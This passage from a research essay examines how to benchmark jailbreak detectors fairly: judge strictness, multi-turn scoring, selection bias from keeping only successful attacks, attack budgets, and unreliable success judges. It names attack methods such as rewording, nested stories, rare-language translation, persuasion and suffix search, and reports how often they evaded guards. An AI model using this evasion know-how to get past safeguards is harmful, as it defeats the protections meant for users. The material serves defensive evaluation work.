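(1/n) Σ I(original, disguised),

where I is 1 if a language model acting as judge finds that the harmful intent has survived, and 0 otherwise.

The rate depends on how strict the judge is. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops a jailbreak attacker and a guard together, gives its judge strict instructions. The judge compares the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential targets or constraints in the original and disguised requests. A shared topic is not enough, and preserving only part of the original request counts as losing it. The judge also may not use the original request to fill in what the disguised one leaves out. Under these instructions, the question about how detective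 novels usually end would fail.

*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) uses a more lenient test. Its attack spreads a request across several parts of a jailbreak template. GPT-4o reads the finished prompt and picks the closest match from a list of 22 harmful requests. It picked the right one 86.59% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. That percentage equals 381 out of 440, which fits 20 templates filled with 22 requests each. If the requests on the list cover different topics, a prompt that has kept only its topic can still pass, so the share of prompts that lost their request could be higher than the 13% GPT-4o got wrong. It could also be lower, because GPT-4o may have misread some prompts that kept the request.

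Researchers can also check the reply. Kramár and colleagues rewrote harmful queries as narratives to test their monitors for Gemini. They counted an attack as successful only if it escaped the monitor and drew a reply at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original query. A rewrite that had lost the request would fail because it would draw a harmless reply. But a rewrite that kept the request would also fail if the model refused, so this check can't measure drift by itself. A researcher could separate the two cases by also sending the rewrite to the model without safety training, which should rarely refuse.

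Excluding drifted inputs leaves gaps in the grid. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* fills them with prompts from a different attack in the same category. That works for a benchmark that reports results by category, but in a detector test it would mix two attacks in one column. Rerunning the same attack on the same item is better.

The benchmark's choice of requests is also meant to prevent failures. For each of 11 kinds of harm, two reviewers chose 24 requests from 75 candidates, favouring short, direct ones that are easy to transform. This keeps more cells intact, but the results may not carry over to long or indirect requests.

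### Requests spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the first message might ask about the novel's setting, and the murderer might not come up until the sixth. If the researcher treats every message as a separate attacked input, a detector that correctly passes the first five and flags the sixth gets a hit rate of 17%.

Scoring only the last message is also a problem, because that message may mean little without the earlier ones. *JailMeter* judges multi-turn attacks by the target model's final reply, as the papers that introduced such attacks generally do. This is reasonable for deciding whether an attack worked, but a detector should ideally flag the attack before that reply.

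Each item in the grid should therefore usually be a whole conversation, which counts as a hit if the detector flags it at any point before the harmful reply. Benign conversations must also be scored whole, and the threshold set on those scores, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of benign messages would flag nearly 10% of ten-message benign conversations if its errors were independent.

### Attacks that bring their own items

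HADES, one of the six attacks in the test by Liang and colleagues, comes with a dataset covering five categories of prohibited questions. The requests behind the other five attacks cover 13 scenarios.

HADES was also unusually easy to distinguish from harmless inputs on two of the three models. On LLaVA, the detector's layer-by-layer danger estimates for HADES overlapped with those for harmless inputs by 23% on average, compared with 32% to 62% for the other attacks. This could be because of the way HADES builds its images or because its questions are more blatant.

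The best fix would be to run HADES on the 400 shared items. If that isn't possible, the researcher can run the other attacks on the HADES questions. Restricting the comparison to categories that both datasets cover would take less work, but it would only make the topics similar. The requests would still differ in wording and difficulty.

Counting the distinct requests behind each attack quickly reveals this problem. This check matters most for released collections of finished prompts, such as the SAA prompts, which all shared one request. When Tehabsim and colleagues built their replacement set of 850 requests, they reused the released suffixes without optimising them again, so some may no longer work on the new requests. The replacement set is therefore suitable for measuring how many attempts a detector catches, but less so for measuring how much harm it prevents.

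### Missing cells

The same release has 500 prompts from nanoGCG, a suffix attack, for each of three target models, but only 42 for Llama-2. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, MTK caught 42.9% of the Llama-2 prompts and between 87.6% and 95.2% of those for the other models. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the 42 prompts runs from about 29% to 58%, but the missing prompts might. If the release kept only suffixes that worked, and few worked on Llama-2, those 42 requests may differ from the rest.

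Three variants of a persuasion attack have even fewer prompts. They differ in which model reworded the requests.

| Model that reworded the requests | Prompts | MTK on Llama-2 | MTK on Llama-3 | MTK on Mistral | MTK on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 73.7% | 68.4% | 36.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama-2 | 37 | 24.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

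Llama-2's rewordings had the lowest hit rate on every target, but this may not mean that Llama-2 writes the stealthiest prompts. The three models' prompt counts add up to exactly 100, which suggests that they come from a single sample of 100 prompts, divided by which model wrote each one. If so, the variants may have no requests in common, and the difference in hit rate could come from the requests rather than the rewording.

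Small cells can also distort an average over families. MTK's mean hit rate counts each variant as one of twelve families, so one of the 19 GPT-3.5 prompts moves the mean as much as 26 prompts from a family of 500. A results table should give the number of inputs in each column and the number of items shared by all columns.

### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Many cells are missing because researchers discard failed attacks. For *JailMeter*, researchers applied 11 attacks to 60 questions, discarded those of the 660 resulting inputs that GPT-4o mini refused, and labelled 330 of the rest. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the final dataset covers only eight attacks, so three seem to have been dropped entirely. Only 73 of the 330 replies count as successful jailbreaks. This selection suits a dataset meant to give judges difficult cases, but the result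 would make a poor grid for testing detectors.

Here is an invented example of how selection changes a hit rate. Of 100 items, 50 are blunt requests and 50 are mild. A detector catches 90% of the blunt requests and 50% of the mild ones under either of two attacks, so its overall hit rate is 70% for both. Attack A is strong and succeeds on 45 blunt and 45 mild requests. Attack B is weak and succeeds on 5 blunt and 35 mild ones, because the model refuses most blunt requests. Four of the blunt requests and 32 of the mild ones succeed under both attacks.

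| Inputs in the test | Number for A | Number for B | Hit rate for A | Hit rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's successes | 90 | 40 | 70% | 55% |
| Items on which both succeeded | 36 | 36 | 54% | 54% |
| Each attack's successes, reweighted | 90 | 40 | 70% | 70% |
| All attempts | 100 | 100 | 70% | 70% |

Keeping each attack's successes creates a 15-point gap between two attacks that are equally easy to detect.

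Using only the items on which every attack succeeds removes the gap, but nearly all of those items are mild, so the result no longer describes the original list. The shared set also shrinks quickly as the researcher adds attacks. If six attacks each succeed on a random half of the items, all six succeed on fewer than 2% of them.

Reweighting gives blunt and mild requests the same weight they had in the original list. It recovers the correct 70% here, but half of B's result now depends on five inputs, and the standard error is about 8 points instead of the 4 points for all attempts. The researcher also has to know which property of the items affected success. If B had succeeded on no blunt requests, reweighting could not have made up for the missing inputs.

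Reweighting can also fail if the detector scores successful and failed attacks differently among requests of the same kind. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of detectors that score harmfulness from a model's internal signals, found that successful attacks tended to get lower scores than failed ones. One possible reason is that the model refuses requests it represents as harmful, so the attacks that succeed are those it represents as harmless, and the detector gives these low scores. In the invented example, the detector would then be more likely to miss B's five successful blunt requests than the other 45, and reweighting would give a hit rate below 70%. The evidence is limited, since the study had only 27 successful attacks on Llama and 10 on Qwen.

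Keeping all the attempts is therefore the best default. It needs no assumptions about why attacks fail, and it keeps the item set fixed. An attack that searches for a prompt should save its best candidate for every item, even if the search failed. The researcher should mark the cells from failed searches, because they can inflate a detector's score, as they did for Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe on Llama-2. If an operator mainly cares about harmful answers, a second table can give the results for shared successes.

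### Attacks of unequal strength

Even a complete grid can compare a strong version of one attack with a weak version of another. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of the genetic search's attempts but 19% of the language model's, even though the language model had a thirtieth of the search budget. The language model's rate was fairly stable, at 22%, 17% and 19% in three runs with different random seeds.

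The guard had almost no effect on the language model's attack, which succeeded in 58 of 300 attempts with the guard and, in separate runs, 67 of 300 without it. A test with only the genetic search would have missed this and made the guard look almost impenetrable.

The target model also affects the attack's strength. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search is designed to raise the log-probability of a compliant opening to the reply. The maximum is zero, and with the same settings the median reached −0.001 on Vicuna and −1.339 on Llama-2, so the search had nearly finished on Vicuna but still had room to improve on Llama-2. Comparing a detector's results on the two models therefore also means comparing a nearly finished attack with an unfinished one. Reporting the search's objective value along with the hit rate would show this difference.

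An attack may also have an advantage against a model that helped to create it. In the MLCommons benchmark, one attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts. The researchers used a version of the same model, along with two others, to choose the attacks' settings, and included it among the eight systems in the final test. They noticed the overlap between prompt writer and tested system only after collecting the replies, and acknowledge that the benchmark may exaggerate how much the attacks weaken this model. They plan to check for such overlaps before testing the next version. The same caution applies when testing a detector that reads the activations of a model used to build the attacks.

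Changing how many tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on the same 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, while DeepInception, which uses a nested story, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one try. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five tries, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

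The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment, so they describe the difference without claiming it is statistically significant. They recommend reporting results at several budgets and giving the unaltered requests as many tries as the attacks.

To test a detector, the researcher can save the prompts each attack has produced after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and score them all. If the hit rate changes with the number of candidates, a comparison at only one number could mislead. Attacks that try the same number of candidates can still use different amounts of compute, since some also call other models or compute gradients. Results also depend on the random seed, so each attack needs several complete runs.

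### Whether a failed attack counts

Suppose an attacker sends the scene with the retired inspector and the model refuses to name the murderer. An operator who wants to find people attempting jailbreaks would still want the detector to flag the scene, but one who only wants to prevent harmful answers would not need it to.

Counting attempted jailbreaks rather than successful ones makes detectors easier to compare. If the attack has kept the original request, an attempt's label depends only on how the researcher made the input. A success label also depends on the target model, its settings and the judge.

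Jailbreak success has no standard definition. The MLCommons researchers note that it can mean that the model didn't explicitly refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that it fulfilled the harmful request. They give these differences as one reason they couldn't always reproduce published success rates.

The number of items left can depend on how attack success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues judged their attacks in three ways: by checking only for refusal phrases, by using a trained classifier, and by having Qwen3-30B apply the criteria of StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is. For four of the attacks, the table shows how many of 150 cases (50 requests on three models) counted as successful under each method.

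| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR (rewording) | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| DeepInception (nested story) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 93 | 10 | 79 |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and worst by the third. A detector test that kept only successful attacks would include 144 translated inputs with one judge and 4 with another. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it.

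The trained classifier accepted more translations than the StrongREJECT criteria did, but it was stricter on DeepInception, accepting none of the replies. Adjusting a single threshold therefore would not make the two judges agree.

### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on two human-labelled datasets. Five of the six needed a general language model, and the study used the same one for all five. One judge, JADES, breaks a harmful question into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. On the first dataset, which had 400 replies, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench judge 88.3%.

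The second dataset, 330 replies from *JailMeter*, contains no refusals and is harder. The published percentages can be used to calculate how many replies three of the judges would have kept as successful jailbreaks. Human labelers marked 73 as successful.

| Judge | Accuracy | Replies kept | Real successes kept | Failures kept | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
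| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

The judges label similar numbers of replies as successful jailbreaks, so their attack success rates would look alike. But more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge labels as successes are failures, and it misses a quarter of the real successes. A detector test based on its labels would therefore include many failed attacks.

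Tests of judges can disagree as well. *JailMeter* reported 97.27% accuracy for its own judge on these 330 replies. In the later comparison, JADES had the highest accuracy at 95.2%, so the JailMeter judge must have scored below its original result. The change of underlying language model may explain the drop. The datasets also define success differently. The first counts partial answers as successes when there are only two labels, while *JailMeter* requires a complete answer.

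A judge's verdict can depend on which version of the request it is given. *SoK* (2025), a survey and evaluation of prompt security, gave the HarmBench judge the same saved replies to one attack twice, once with the original request and once with the attacked prompt. The share marked as harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. The MLCommons benchmark uses the original request as context when an attack has obscured it. This is the natural choice for a fixed-item comparison because all the attacks share the original request.

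Human checks of automated labels have found errors in both directions. In Tehabsim and colleagues' audit, 3 of 40 replies marked as harmful met a stricter standard of actionable harm, which suggests that automated labels can greatly overstate success. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the automated labels understated success. One author labelled 618 replies without seeing the automated verdicts and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so it doesn't show the error rate for ordinary replies. The two studies also used different judges and different standards of harm.

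Some replies go unscored because the judge refuses to rate them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second judge rated 167 of those harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. It wouldn't have changed the rate for the guard model under the genetic search, because the guard blocked nearly every prompt before there was a reply to judge. A limitation in the evaluator can also exclude a whole attack, which is why the MLCommons researchers ran twelve attacks but left one out of their results.

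None of these errors affects the main hit rate if it covers all attempts. The researcher can report attack success separately, naming the judge and the request it saw, and have people check a sample of replies from each attack family. A judge that works well on role-play may do badly on translations, so its overall accuracy is not enough.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

When an attacker adjusts an attack to each detector, the inputs the detectors receive share only the underlying request, so the results can't show whether two detectors would miss the same input.
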